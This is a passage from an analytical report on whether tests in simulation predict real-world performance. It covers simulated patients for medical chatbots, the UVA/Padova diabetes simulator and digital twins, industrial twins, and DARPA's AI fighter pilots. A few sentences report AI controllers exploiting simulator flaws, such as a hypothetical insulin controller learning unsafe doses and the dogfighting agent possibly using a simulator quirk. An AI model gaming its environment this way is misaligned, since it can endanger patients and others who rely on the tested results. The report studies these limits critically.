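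*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated psychiatric patients from 1,193 hospital records. It splits each patient's history into topics, and the model playing the patient draws only on the topic the doctor has raised. The model then rewrites its answer to match how the real patient spoke and behaved, as recorded in the psychiatric examination.

### Plausible patients and typical patients

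Chen and colleagues checked their simulated patients by having two senior physicians review 32 complete consultations, two from each of the 16 AI models in the study. In each pair, one patient had a standard persona and the other a difficult one. The physicians, who rarely disagreed with each other, judged that 96.9 per cent of the patients' replies agreed with the record and that a real patient could plausibly have given 93.8 per cent of them. They also judged that the patients kept to their personas in 87.5 per cent of the consultations.

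The first two figures are rates per reply, and a consultation has several replies. If errors were independent, a consultation with five replies would have a 27 per cent chance of containing at least one implausible reply and a 15 per cent chance of containing at least one factual error. The physicians also had to count greetings and other replies without medical content as factually correct, which raises the factual accuracy figure. The persona figure corresponds to 28 consultations out of 32. If all four failures involved difficult patients, only 12 of the 16 difficult patients behaved as intended.

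A bigger limitation is that the physicians judged whether replies were plausible, not whether the patients as a group were typical. Suppose half of a clinic's patients can't say when their pain began, while every simulated patient can. A reviewer would approve each simulated reply, yet the test would be too easy. Finding this fault would require comparing simulated consultations with recordings of real ones. Written records help only a little, because they don't show how many questions the doctor needed to ask. In those that Chen and colleagues used, the patient's opening complaint contains 2.2 symptoms on average and the full record 4.9, so the doctor had to draw out more than half of them.

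Yang and colleagues asked 22 people, eight psychiatrists or psychologists and 14 medical trainees, to rate the simulated psychiatric patients and the test as a whole. The average rating was 3.88 out of 5, and 69.9 per cent of the answers were positive. The answers were most positive about the simulation's suitability for training (84.8 per cent) and its credibility as a test (75 per cent). If everyone answered every question, the other three topics (clinical realism, faithfulness to the patient and differences between patients) averaged only about 63 per cent.

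Yang and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the patient, and their results show that accuracy and realism are separate qualities:

| How the patient was built | Precision | Invented content | Realism (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply receives the record | 86.1% | 7.8% | 2.12 |
| Rewriting for manner only | 85.7% | 9.0% | 4.12 |
| Recall by topic only | 91.6% | 4.5% | 3.55 |
| Both | 93.3% | 3.1% | 4.17 |

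A model given only the patient's record was fairly accurate but not at all convincing. Rewriting its answers nearly doubled the realism score without making the content more accurate. A simulated patient with depression who recites their history in fluent, well-organised sentences can get every fact right and still show no sign of depression in how they speak. This removes some of the evidence a psychiatrist needs for the diagnosis.

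The rewritten replies describe the patient's behaviour in writing. This makes the doctor's job easier, because noticing slow speech or restlessness in a real patient takes skill. GPT-5.5 still recovered only 56 per cent of the information about patients' mental state, compared with 85 per cent for their main complaint.

Simulated patients may also change how human clinicians behave. The psychiatrists and psychologists who took the test scored 1.22 out of 5 for empathy, lower than every AI model. They may have seen no reason to comfort a computer program, or the AI system that scored the conversations may have given higher scores for explicit sympathy. In either case, the score is a poor guide to how they treat people in distress, so it is not a good standard for judging an AI's empathy.

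### Patients who communicate badly

Many simulated patients are too helpful. They answer clearly and completely, while real ones forget dates, ramble or hide their drinking. Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, measured how much this helpfulness matters by giving simulated patients six kinds of communication problem:

- poor memory, such as uncertainty about when a pain began
- limited medical vocabulary, such as "sugar" for diabetes
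- anxiety that exaggerates symptoms
- rambling
- concealment of embarrassing facts
- fixed beliefs picked up online, such as "this is definitely Lupus"

They used 300 cases, some synthetic and some from the records of an emergency department. Seven openly available models played the doctor, first with clear patients and then with patients who each had two of the problems, at mild to fairly severe levels. Every model made more mistakes with the second group:

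| Model | Correct with clear patients | Correct with difficult patients | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2% | 63.1% | 16.1 |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 |

Consultations also became 34 to 55 per cent longer. Meditron, OpenBioLLM and BioMistral had extra medical training, but they lost about as much accuracy as general models of similar size. The most common cause of a wrong diagnosis was irrelevant talk that misled the model. For example, if a patient with pneumonia talks about a recent family trip, the model may look for tropical infections.

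Testing with the clear patients greatly overstated the models' accuracy but ranked all seven in the same order as testing with the difficult ones, with a correlation above 0.99. Four models correctly diagnosed at least 75 per cent of the clear patients, but none reached that level with the difficult ones.

Some of the drop could come from invented symptoms. A model told to act confused may make one up, which gives the AI doctor wrong facts as well as badly expressed ones. Mansouri and colleagues therefore added a second step that compared each medical claim with the patient's record and a large medical vocabulary, and sent the reply back if it contained an invention. This reduced the rate of invented content from 24.2 to 6.7 per cent, while the realism rating fell only from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5. A physician and a nurse found no false facts in 93.3 per cent of the conversations they checked.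 Even if false facts turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one in all the remaining conversations, they would explain less than 7 points of the drop.

Both groups of patients were simulated, although Mansouri and colleagues call the drop in accuracy a sim-to-real gap. Each of the six problems is based on medical research, but the researchers chose how many to give each patient and how severe to make them. When each patient had only one problem, accuracy fell by 9.7 points. The experiment therefore shows that the models are sensitive to poor communication, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy they would lose in a particular clinic.

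Newer models may also cope better with difficult patients. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the Google model that Liévin and colleagues started from, produced a good list of possible diagnoses in 86.4 per cent of ordinary simulated consultations, and in 81 per cent of those with patients designed to mislead it or play down their symptoms. That drop is smaller than the one in VeriSim, but the cases and scoring differ, so it is only weak evidence that newer models do better.

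### Practising on simulated patients

Liévin and colleagues trained Gemini 3.5 Flash by reinforcement learning on about 57,000 simulated cases. In each case, the model interviewed the patient, submitted a diagnosis and a management plan, and received a score from another Gemini model. With the misleading patients, the share of good diagnoses rose from 81 to 88 per cent. The model missed a warning sign of serious illness in 31.5 per cent of consultations, down from 45.5 per cent.

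The same simulator and scoring system produced these results, so Liévin and colleagues rely mainly on tests with other simulated patients. In 97 cases written with clinicians, physicians who didn't know which version was which preferred the trained one 87.6 per cent of the time. On two sets of cases from AgentClinic, an independent test, the trained model was 4.2 and 6.5 points more accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant.

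The physicians also judged 99 of 100 consultations realistic. Liévin and colleagues conclude that current realism is "sufficient to develop transferable competencies". But the physicians rated the patients in the clinician-written test, not those in the training simulator. A narrower version of the claim is still reasonable, because training improved the model's performance with patients it had not practised on. Those patients were all simulated too, however, and Liévin and colleagues say that transfer to real patient care remains an open question.

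The paper lists several reasons for caution. The model was trained only in text, with simulated English-speaking patients from the United States. It could recommend a test but never received the result, and nobody could see whether its treatment worked. The AI scorer also favoured the trained model more than clinicians did.

The cancer specialists who reviewed some of the consultations also noticed that the trained model often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm a person who has just learnt that they may have cancer. Training probably did little to discourage this habit, because a simulated patient can answer the first question and wait calmly for the next message.

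Training on simulated patients can also fail to transfer to other simulated patients. DoctorAgent-RL, a small medical model, learnt in a simulator where it could only ask questions and give a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues then tested it in their simulated GP practice, where it could also order tests and refer patients. It diagnosed 41 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 40.4 per cent for the general model it was based on. It used almost all of its ten turns, more than a third of them to repeat questions. According to Liévin and colleagues, its developers had validated its questioning with real patients. The failure may therefore have come less from the simulated patients than from the decisions that the training simulator left out.

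### When real people use the chatbot

Even a perfect imitation of a patient's answers would cover only half of the exchange, because a person who consults a chatbot also has to decide what to tell it, understand its reply and act on it. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes how Bean and colleagues tested this with 1,298 members of the public. The participants worked through ten medical scenarios, either with one of three language models or, in the control group, without one.

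Working alone, the models did well on the scenarios. But the people who used them were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and worse at identifying the relevant conditions. Participants often left out information the model needed and had trouble using its suggestions.

Both this experiment and the AMIE study used invented illnesses, but they marked different things. In the AMIE study, AMIE led the interviews with actors, and the researchers marked its list of diagnoses. Bean and colleagues marked the conclusions that participants reached after using a chatbot. A chatbot that named the right disease could therefore get full marks in an AMIE-style test but a poor result in Bean and colleagues' test, if its user misread the answer and wrongly decided to stay at home.

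VeriSim's forgetful and rambling patients imitate the first problem, incomplete information. They can't imitate the second, because the test ends when the AI gives its diagnosis. The tests by Chen and Liévin and their colleagues also score the AI's plan, but they don't ask the patient to explain it or choose what to do next. To predict a result like Bean's, a simulated user would have to read the chatbot's advice, make its own decision, and misunderstand the advice about as often as people do. A language model may be poorly suited to this, since it usually understands medical text better than the people it imitates.

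Medical expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* also describes a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked on diagnostic cases. Access to a language model didn't improve their reasoning by a statistically significant amount compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. A hospital that plans to give its doctors a chatbot therefore needs to test them together.

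### From patient actors to a clinic

Researchers have since tested AMIE with real patients rather than actors. Brodeur and colleagues tried it in a primary care clinic, and Liévin and colleagues report that its conversations were safe and its clinical reasoning promising. This evidence is important because the patients had their own illnesses and worries instead of following a script. It also answers some doubts about whether people would talk to such a system in a working clinic.

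But the two studies measured different things. Tu and colleagues used actors, so they knew the right diagnosis in advance and could compare AMIE with physicians on the same cases. Brodeur and colleagues ran a feasibility study, which mainly tests whether a system can be used safely in a clinic. Good results in both studies don't establish that AMIE's accuracy with actors predicts its accuracy with patients, or that it would still outperform physicians with real patients. They also don't show whether patients recover sooner or have fewer missed illnesses when a clinic uses the system.

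### What a simulated consultation leaves out

Simulated patients are best at reproducing the part of a consultation in which a doctor collects facts by asking questions. They can withhold a drug's name until asked for it, so that an AI does worse if it stops asking questions too early. They also help developers find a model's weaknesses. If a model misses a heart attack because a simulated patient can't remember when the pain began, developers have good reason to fix that weakness before any real patient uses the model.

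Simulated conversations are much shorter than real ones. Liévin and colleagues report that recorded clinic visits average about 150 spoken turns, compared with about 21 in AMIE's text consultations. Some of what happens in a spoken visit matters to the diagnosis, though much of it may not. A doctor can hear breathlessness or see a patient wince, while a chatbot has to ask about such signs. Real patients also ask their own questions and may become more open as they come to trust the doctor. Mansouri and colleagues say their simulator still lacks both behaviors.

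Simulated patients also provide weaker evidence about the decision to treat or refer at the end of the visit. In the simulated GP practice, 284 of the 485 test cases called for treatment by the GP and 201 for referral to a specialist, so a program that never referred anyone would have been right 58.6 per cent of the time. The best of the 16 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 60.2 per cent of the time, and the other 15 scored below 58.6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 70 per cent, but failed to refer 67.2 per cent of the patients who needed a specialist.

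These results could mean that the models are dangerously overconfident, or that the right answer depends on local custom. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the referrals reflect the norms of particular institutions, which a model can't learn by questioning the patient. Giving the same simulated patients to GPs from the same practices and to GPs from elsewhere would help to separate the two explanations.

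A direct test of simulated patients would pair each one with a real person. A clinic that already lets a chatbot interview its patients could build a simulated copy of each patient from the physician's notes and have the same chatbot interview the copy. The physician's notes are needed because a copy built from the chatbot's own transcript could answer only the questions the chatbot had already asked. Comparing the diagnoses from the two interviews for each patient would give the correlation between simulated and real results, which determines how many real consultations the simulated ones can replace.

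## When can a digital twin of a body or an industrial plant be trusted for testing?

Researchers testing an AI system that controls treatment need equations that model the body's response, because a language model playing a patient can describe symptoms but can't show what a drug would do to the body. A widely used example is the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova.

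People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels over years, while too much can quickly deprive the brain of glucose. An artificial pancreas measures glucose under the skin, and a control program sets how much insulin the pump delivers. Developers need to know how the program behaves before anyone wears the device.

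UVA/Padova is not strictly a digital twin, because its virtual patients don't correspond to particular people. Researchers can make a twin by fitting the simulator's equations to one person's data, but this raises problems that a virtual population avoids.

### How the virtual patients work

The simulator tracks glucose as it enters and leaves the blood:

rate of change = output of the liver + absorption from food − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss in urine − net flow into other tissues

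Insulin makes the liver release less glucose and makes muscle and fat use more. Both effects are delayed because insulin from the pump has to travel from under the skin into the blood. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a model with 26 adjustable parameters, such as how strongly the liver responds to insulin. The researchers also simulated the pump and the errors of commercial glucose sensors. A sensor that reads too high now will probably still read too high a few minutes later, so adding independent random errors to each reading would be unrealistic.

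The developers built the virtual patients from detailed measurements of 204 people without diabetes. They estimated each person's parameters, then calculated the averages and how the parameters varied together. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains that they changed some averages to represent diabetes, for example by raising the liver's output, and drew 100 virtual adults at random. They changed the averages again to produce 100 children, with higher insulin sensitivity, and 100 adolescents, with lower.

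Randomly drawn parameters can describe a body that could not exist. The 2013 version therefore rejects any virtual patient whose glucose would settle at 300 mg/dl or less without insulin (the usual target is 70 to 180), or whose combination of parameters is too far from the average. The second rule may also exclude some real but unusual people, whom a controller is most likely to fail.

### Why the US regulator accepted it

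In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of artificial pancreas controllers. Three months later, it allowed a clinical trial based on simulated tests alone. Kovatchev and colleagues, who built the simulator, argue that 300 varied virtual patients represent the differences between people better than a small group of animals does. *Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating one patient's day takes less than two seconds, so simulating a day for all 300 would take less than ten minutes.

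Testers can also try things that would be too dangerous in people or animals. In one simulation, a broken pump emptied its entire 300-unit reservoir of insulin at full speed. Blood glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dl in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, but took more than two hours to fall that far in one with low sensitivity. Designers can use such results to decide how quickly an alarm has to sound.

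The acceptance covered only certain tests that come before a clinical trial, so if a danger did not show up in simulation, the doctors supervising the trial could still notice it. Kovatchev and colleagues warned that good performance in simulation does not guarantee the same in people, and thought it premature to call the simulator FDA-approved. Later papers often do so anyway. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, for example, calls it approved and credits it with "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability".

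### How its predictions compared with trials

Before 2008, the developers of the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator had checked that it could reproduce the range of people's responses to insulin and some glucose records from clinical studies. But in later trials of the artificial pancreas, real patients had low glucose much more often than the virtual ones, according to *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014). One likely reason was that the equations understated the effect of insulin when glucose was already low. The 2013 version corrected this and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

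Visentin and colleagues compared both versions with 24 real patients, who each ate two dinners and two breakfasts in hospital. For each of the 96 meals, they gave the same food and insulin to 100 virtual adults and kept the one whose glucose curve was the best match. Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, gives the detailed results:

| Measure | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
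|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dl) | 156.9 | 155.9 | 157.3 |
| Episodes of high glucose | 72 | 61 | 67 |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Share of time with low glucose | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |

The 2008 version got the average almost exactly right but produced only about half the real number of episodes of low glucose, the most immediate danger. A developer who checked only the average would have missed this error. The 2013 version came much closer on the number of episodes but overstated the time spent with low glucose by about half. This error is safer for a first test, although it could lead a developer to reject a good controller or make it too cautious.

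This is a fairly easy test, because the researchers picked the best match from 100 virtual patients after seeing the real result. It shows that the virtual population includes someone who responds like each real patient did at each meal, but not that the simulator could have predicted that response beforehand. No single virtual patient could match the same person at both dinner and breakfast. Paired real and virtual patients also differed by an average of 67 per cent in how much carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers.

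### What the simulator leaves out

The FDA accepted both versions for a single meal only. Dalla Man and colleagues acknowledge that simulations of several meals would not be realistic, because a virtual patient's parameters stay the same all day. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal*, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) extended the simulator to a full day. They let insulin sensitivity vary between meals and added the rise in glucose that many patients have around dawn.

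Exercise, which can lower glucose sharply, is a bigger omission. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* reports that UVA/Padova does not model it. The paper used a different simulator, whose virtual patients were based on data from 20 people who had exercised during the study. The published UVA/Padova equations have no term for illness either, although an infection can make a patient need much more insulin.

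The simulator models the patient's body but not the patient's decisions. Testers enter a schedule of meals and the amount of carbohydrate in each. They can add mistakes, such as a forgotten dose or a wrong carbohydrate estimate, but they have to decide how often these happen. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a related simulator in which the AI suggests insulin doses and meals, and the result depends partly on whether the patient complies. This is closer to how people use advice, but its assumptions about compliance limit how realistic it can be.

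### Training AI controllers on virtual patients

Researchers have developed and tested most reinforcement-learning controllers for insulin in the UVA/Padova simulator, according to *GUIDE* (2026). Trial and error with real patients would be dangerous. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a typical test. The controller chose a dose of up to 3 units every three minutes, with a short enforced pause after each dose. The test covered 14 days for each virtual adult, after a 30-day warm-up. The researchers compared the controller with three conventional ones.

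This is far longer than the single day covered by the 2018 version. A long run can show whether a controller is stable, but it shows little about how the controller would cope with a changing body unless the researchers add realistic day-to-day changes.

Testing on new virtual patients also has limits. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) divided 30 virtual patients into 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for the final test. This can expose a controller that works only on the patients it trained with, but not one that exploits an error in the simulator's equations, because all 30 patients share those equations. For example, a controller trained in the 2008 version could have learnt to give large doses because the simulator understated the danger, much as the robot programs learnt to slide along walls.

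Many researchers also use open-source copies instead of the original program. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* uses one because the original accepts only controllers written for a particular commercial software package. A copy may still be good, but the FDA's acceptance of the original is not evidence of that.

### From a population to one patient

Researchers make a twin of one patient by looking for parameter values that reproduce the patient's glucose record. Visentin did this for 47 people with diabetes, using about 20 hours of data from each of three hospital stays. The equations fitted the records closely, but only after he let insulin sensitivity differ between breakfast and the other meals.

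A close fit to the past does not guarantee a good prediction, because different parameter values can produce the same record. Suppose a much simpler model of a meal:

change in glucose = *a* × grams of carbohydrate − *b* × units of insulin

Suppose a model assumes that each gram of carbohydrate raises a patient's glucose by *a* mg/dl and each unit of insulin lowers it by *b* mg/dl. The patient always takes 1 unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and after a meal of 50 grams and 5 units, glucose is 30 mg/dl higher. The values *a* = 3 and *b* = 24 fit this exactly, and so do *a* = 4 and *b* = 34. Any pair for which *a* − *b*/10 = 0.6 will fit every meal as long as the ratio of insulin to food stays the same, so more data of the same kind won't show which pair is right.

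Now an AI controller evaluates a dose of 7 units for the same meal, with blood glucose starting at 100 mg/dl. The first pair of values predicts a safe 82 mg/dl, and the second predicts 62, which is dangerously low. The two twins give the same results for everything the patient has done so far but different results for the new dose. Giving insulin without food, or changing the ratio of insulin to food, would show which twin is right, but doctors can do this only within safe limits.

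The full model has the same problem on a larger scale. Visentin had measurements of glucose and insulin in the blood, but not of how much glucose came from food or the liver, and many combinations could explain the same readings. He therefore looked for the parameters that minimised

mismatch with the patient's data + distance from typical parameter values

Each part is weighted by its uncertainty, so precise measurements count for more, and the second part determines the values that the data cannot. In the simple example, it would select whichever pair was more typical of other patients. This is a sensible guess, but it is based on the population rather than the patient, so it will tend to be least accurate for unusual patients, who may have the most to gain from a personal twin. The margin of error for each parameter was very small, 1.3 per cent on average, which Visentin attributes partly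 to this use of typical values. A small margin therefore does not prove that the values are right for that person.

A twin also has to change as the patient does. It can start from yesterday's parameters and adjust them to today's data, but its designers must decide how quickly old data should lose influence. A twin that adapts slowly may miss the start of an infection, while one that adapts quickly may treat the glucose rise from an unrecorded snack as a change in the body and recommend too much insulin the next day.

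*Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery* (Kovatchev, Colmegna and colleagues, 2025) tested personal twins in a randomised trial. According to the University of Virginia's *CDT researchers find the future of diabetes management isn't automation* (2026), the trial lasted six months and involved 72 people who already used automated insulin delivery. They could try a change, such as a different overnight dose, on their twin before making it in real life, while the system adapted its recommendations to their data. The university describes the results as very positive. But patients could do better because the system adapted or because they paid more attention to their settings, even if the twin's predictions were poor. To check the predictions, researchers would have to record each one before the change and compare it with what happened afterwards.

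Evidence of this kind is scarce for medical twins in general. *Human digital twins in personalized and predictive healthcare* finds few clinical trials of treatment guided by twins. Most of the evidence comes from past records or computer simulations. *From assistance to autonomy* describes a review of 42 studies of heart and circulation twins. Eight of the studies reported more accurate or faster diagnosis, but evidence that patients' health improved was limited.

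### Twins of industrial plants

Engineers have an advantage over doctors, because they can measure a pipe, replace a pump or shut down part of a plant to see what happens. For a water tank, the basic equation is also much simpler than anything in the body:

change in level per hour = (inflow − outflow) ÷ area of the tank

Suppose a tank with a base of 10 square metres should receive 30 cubic metres of water an hour and lose 20, so its level should rise by 1 metre an hour, but it rises by only 0.7 metres. The pump may be worn and delivering 27 cubic metres an hour, or the tank may be leaking 3. Both explanations fit the record, as the two sets of parameters did for the patient. But an engineer can switch off the pump and close the outlet. If the level then falls by 0.3 metres an hour, the tank is leaking.

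The same equation can help an AI system detect an attack. If an intruder makes the level sensor report a steady reading while the flow meters show the tank filling, the readings are inconsistent. This check can work even against an attack that nobody has seen before, because the water still has to go somewhere. However, an intruder who also controls the flow meters can make all the readings agree.

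*A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (2026) describes industrial twins that serve as cyber ranges. AISI's Cooling Tower serves a similar purpose for AI attackers, though it does not imitate a particular site. The survey also describes a system that combines a twin with an intrusion detector and tries to keep the plant stable during an attack. Such tests can find a detector's weaknesses cheaply, but a detector that works on the twin has not been tested with the plant's worn valves and drifting sensors.

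The results can be especially misleading if the detector uses the same equations as the twin. It then has a perfect model of the twin's normal operation and will raise few false alarms, but on the real plant every error in the equations can look like an attack. To measure the difference, engineers could run the same attacks and the same normal operations on the twin and on physical equipment. Researchers have built test plants for this, including a water treatment system called SWaT. Outsiders also need access to the data. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) proposes a way to detect anomalies in industrial control systems, but its data and code are private because of institutional restrictions.

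Conservation laws can't predict when a patient will skip a meal or an operator will switch a pump to manual control. Designers can estimate how often these things happened in the past, but people may behave differently once an AI system is in charge. A patient who trusts an artificial pancreas may stop counting carbohydrates carefully, and an operator who has seen too many false alarms may ignore a real one. Records from before the system was installed don't show these habits, so developers have to look for them in supervised trials with the people who will use it.

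## Do military systems tested in simulators perform the same in the field?

AI pilots that learnt to fly in simulators have since flown real fighter aircraft safely, and mostly as their developers expected. It is harder to say whether they fight as well in the air as in simulation, because the US military has kept most of the results secret. Much of the public evidence comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that tests AI pilots in simulation and then in a modified F-16.

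### A 5–0 win with perfect information

DARPA began with a contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to find out whether AI could learn dogfighting, or close-range combat between fighter aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator around an open-source model of the F-16's flight. In August 2020, the winner among eight teams' agents, from Heron Systems, beat an F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights. The pilot, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, flew with a virtual-reality headset.

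The agents had information that no real aircraft's sensors could supply. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's agent, which also beat a graduate of the course 5–0. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, velocity, attitude and remaining health, and the agents could act on this information 50 times a second. The organisers tried to show Banger equivalent information, but he had to read it from a display while flying.

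The simulated gun was also simpler than a real one. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet,

damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) ÷ 2,500

The simulator had no bullets, so the agents only had to point within 1 degree of a target, while a real pilot has to aim ahead of a moving target because shells take time to arrive. At 2,000 feet, the 1-degree margin forms a cone about 70 feet across, and a sensor error of 1 degree could make a perfectly aimed shot miss. Infrequent sensor readings would also make aiming harder. An aircraft crossing in front of the agent at 500 miles an hour moves about 15 feet between readings taken 50 times a second, but 73 feet between readings taken 10 times a second, which is enough to cross the whole cone at 2,000 feet. The agent could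 predict the movement, but a good opponent would try to move unpredictably.

DARPA's programme manager was cautious about the result. The Next Web (2020) quotes him saying that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed", and says the AI may have been exploiting a quirk of the simulator.

Heron's agent won mainly through accurate head-on gun attacks as the two aircraft first met. In the last fight, Banger survived these early passes by manoeuvring aggressively out of the agent's plane of flight, and lasted longer. By then he had fought the agent only four times, so the 5–0 score is weak evidence of how it would do against pilots who had studied it for weeks.

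### What changed before the AI could fly

The test aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 whose controls can imitate other aircraft. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that AI agents send it commands as if they were controlling its simulated model. This probably makes the transfer from simulation easier than on an ordinary fighter. Agents first flew it in December 2022. A programme official quoted in Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence progresses from simulation dogfighting F-16s to real flight* reported no major problems but some differences from the simulation.

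AI agents had consistently beaten human pilots in the programme's simulations. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that those simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that engineers had to add one before the live dogfights. So some of the simulated wins may have relied on manoeuvres that would have damaged a real aircraft.

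The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Engineers could load new software while the aircraft waited to take off, and the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air. The flights are therefore good evidence that training, flying and correcting an agent works, but weaker evidence that an agent can go straight from a simulator into combat.

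Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, gives an example of such a correction in *Autonomy for the World* (2025). Before a live flight, the company expected an agent to shoot down its opponent in more than 90 per cent of fights it started with the advantage, and to be shot down in fewer than 10 per cent of those it started on the defensive. Engineers then tested the software on the aircraft's hardware. In early flights, the pilots still found the AI too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the opponent, and the engineers added this limit to its training. Shield AI reports an immediate improvement in precision and safety but gives no figures.

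### Safety pilots and flight limits

Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could take over from the AI agent. The aircraft also had "safety trips", software designed to keep the agent within set limits. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet among the criteria for breaking off a fight. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, the minimum altitude was 1,000 feet.

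In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against a real F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones, and finally flew nose to nose with the F-16, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. DefenseScoop reports that the safety pilots never had to activate the safety switch.

These limits also changed the fight. If 1,200 miles an hour was the aircraft's closing speed, an agent attacking head-on would have about 1.1 seconds between reaching the AlphaDogfight gun's maximum range and breaking the 1,000-foot limit, and would have to turn away before then. The tactic that beat Banger would therefore have been hard to repeat, and even a published live win rate could not be compared directly with the 5–0 score.

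Researchers have since tested a more systematic way of enforcing limits on the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses control barrier functions, which restrict how quickly an aircraft may approach a limit. In the simplest form,

rate of descent ≤ *k* × height above the floor

If *k* is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 5,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 500 feet a second, but one 500 feet above it may descend at only 50. The system passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which a pilot tried to break the limits. A human was flying throughout, so an AI agent might still break them with a combination of commands that the pilots did not try.

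### What is known about the results

Officials refused to publish the win-loss ratio from the 2023 dogfights for "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE at the time, said the dogfights were meant to show that the agents could be tested safely, and acknowledged that gaps remained between simulated and real tests.

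Other statements suggest that the AI did well. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that it "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but did not make clear whether he meant simulated or real fights. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against* (Copp, 2024) reports that by May 2024 some versions were beating human pilots in the air. Shield AI's co-founder claimed in an interview that its AI fighter pilot won 99.9 per cent of engagements, but did not specify the opponents or the conditions.

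None of these accounts gives the number of real fights, the starting positions and the outcomes, so outsiders can't calculate the difference between simulated and real performance. The people making the claims also had a stake in the technology. Kendall was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 AI-enabled aircraft, and Shield AI sells AI pilots. The public evidence on safety is stronger. The agents flew a fighter close to another aircraft at high speed, and the programme reported no violations of its training rules.

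### Flights in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Lockheed Martin and the US Air Force Test Pilot School trained agents to dodge missiles in a project called Have Remy. They started with simple simulations and randomly varied the conditions, hoping the real ones would fall within the range. A similar approach, training with false alarms, helped the defensive network agents. The best Have Remy agents then moved through increasingly detailed simulations, and at least five flew the X-62A that autumn, according to Aerospace America.

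The aircraft mostly did what the crew expected, but in one flight, to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down, and the crew floated out of their seats. The participants agreed that the agents had transferred to real flight. The flights tested only the transfer of the agents' flying. They didn't test whether the agents would survive a real missile, because the missiles existed only in software and the team wasn't trying to measure how many the agents avoided.

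In the X-62A's next tests, in April 2026, an agent used a real infrared sensor to follow a real T-38 jet and steer into position to intercept it. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that test aircraft usually receive simulated sensor data, because real data are noisy and incomplete, which makes other problems harder to isolate. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. This is an important advance on 2020, when agents had perfect information, but the company doesn't report how many attempts failed, or whether the T-38 tried to escape or hide.

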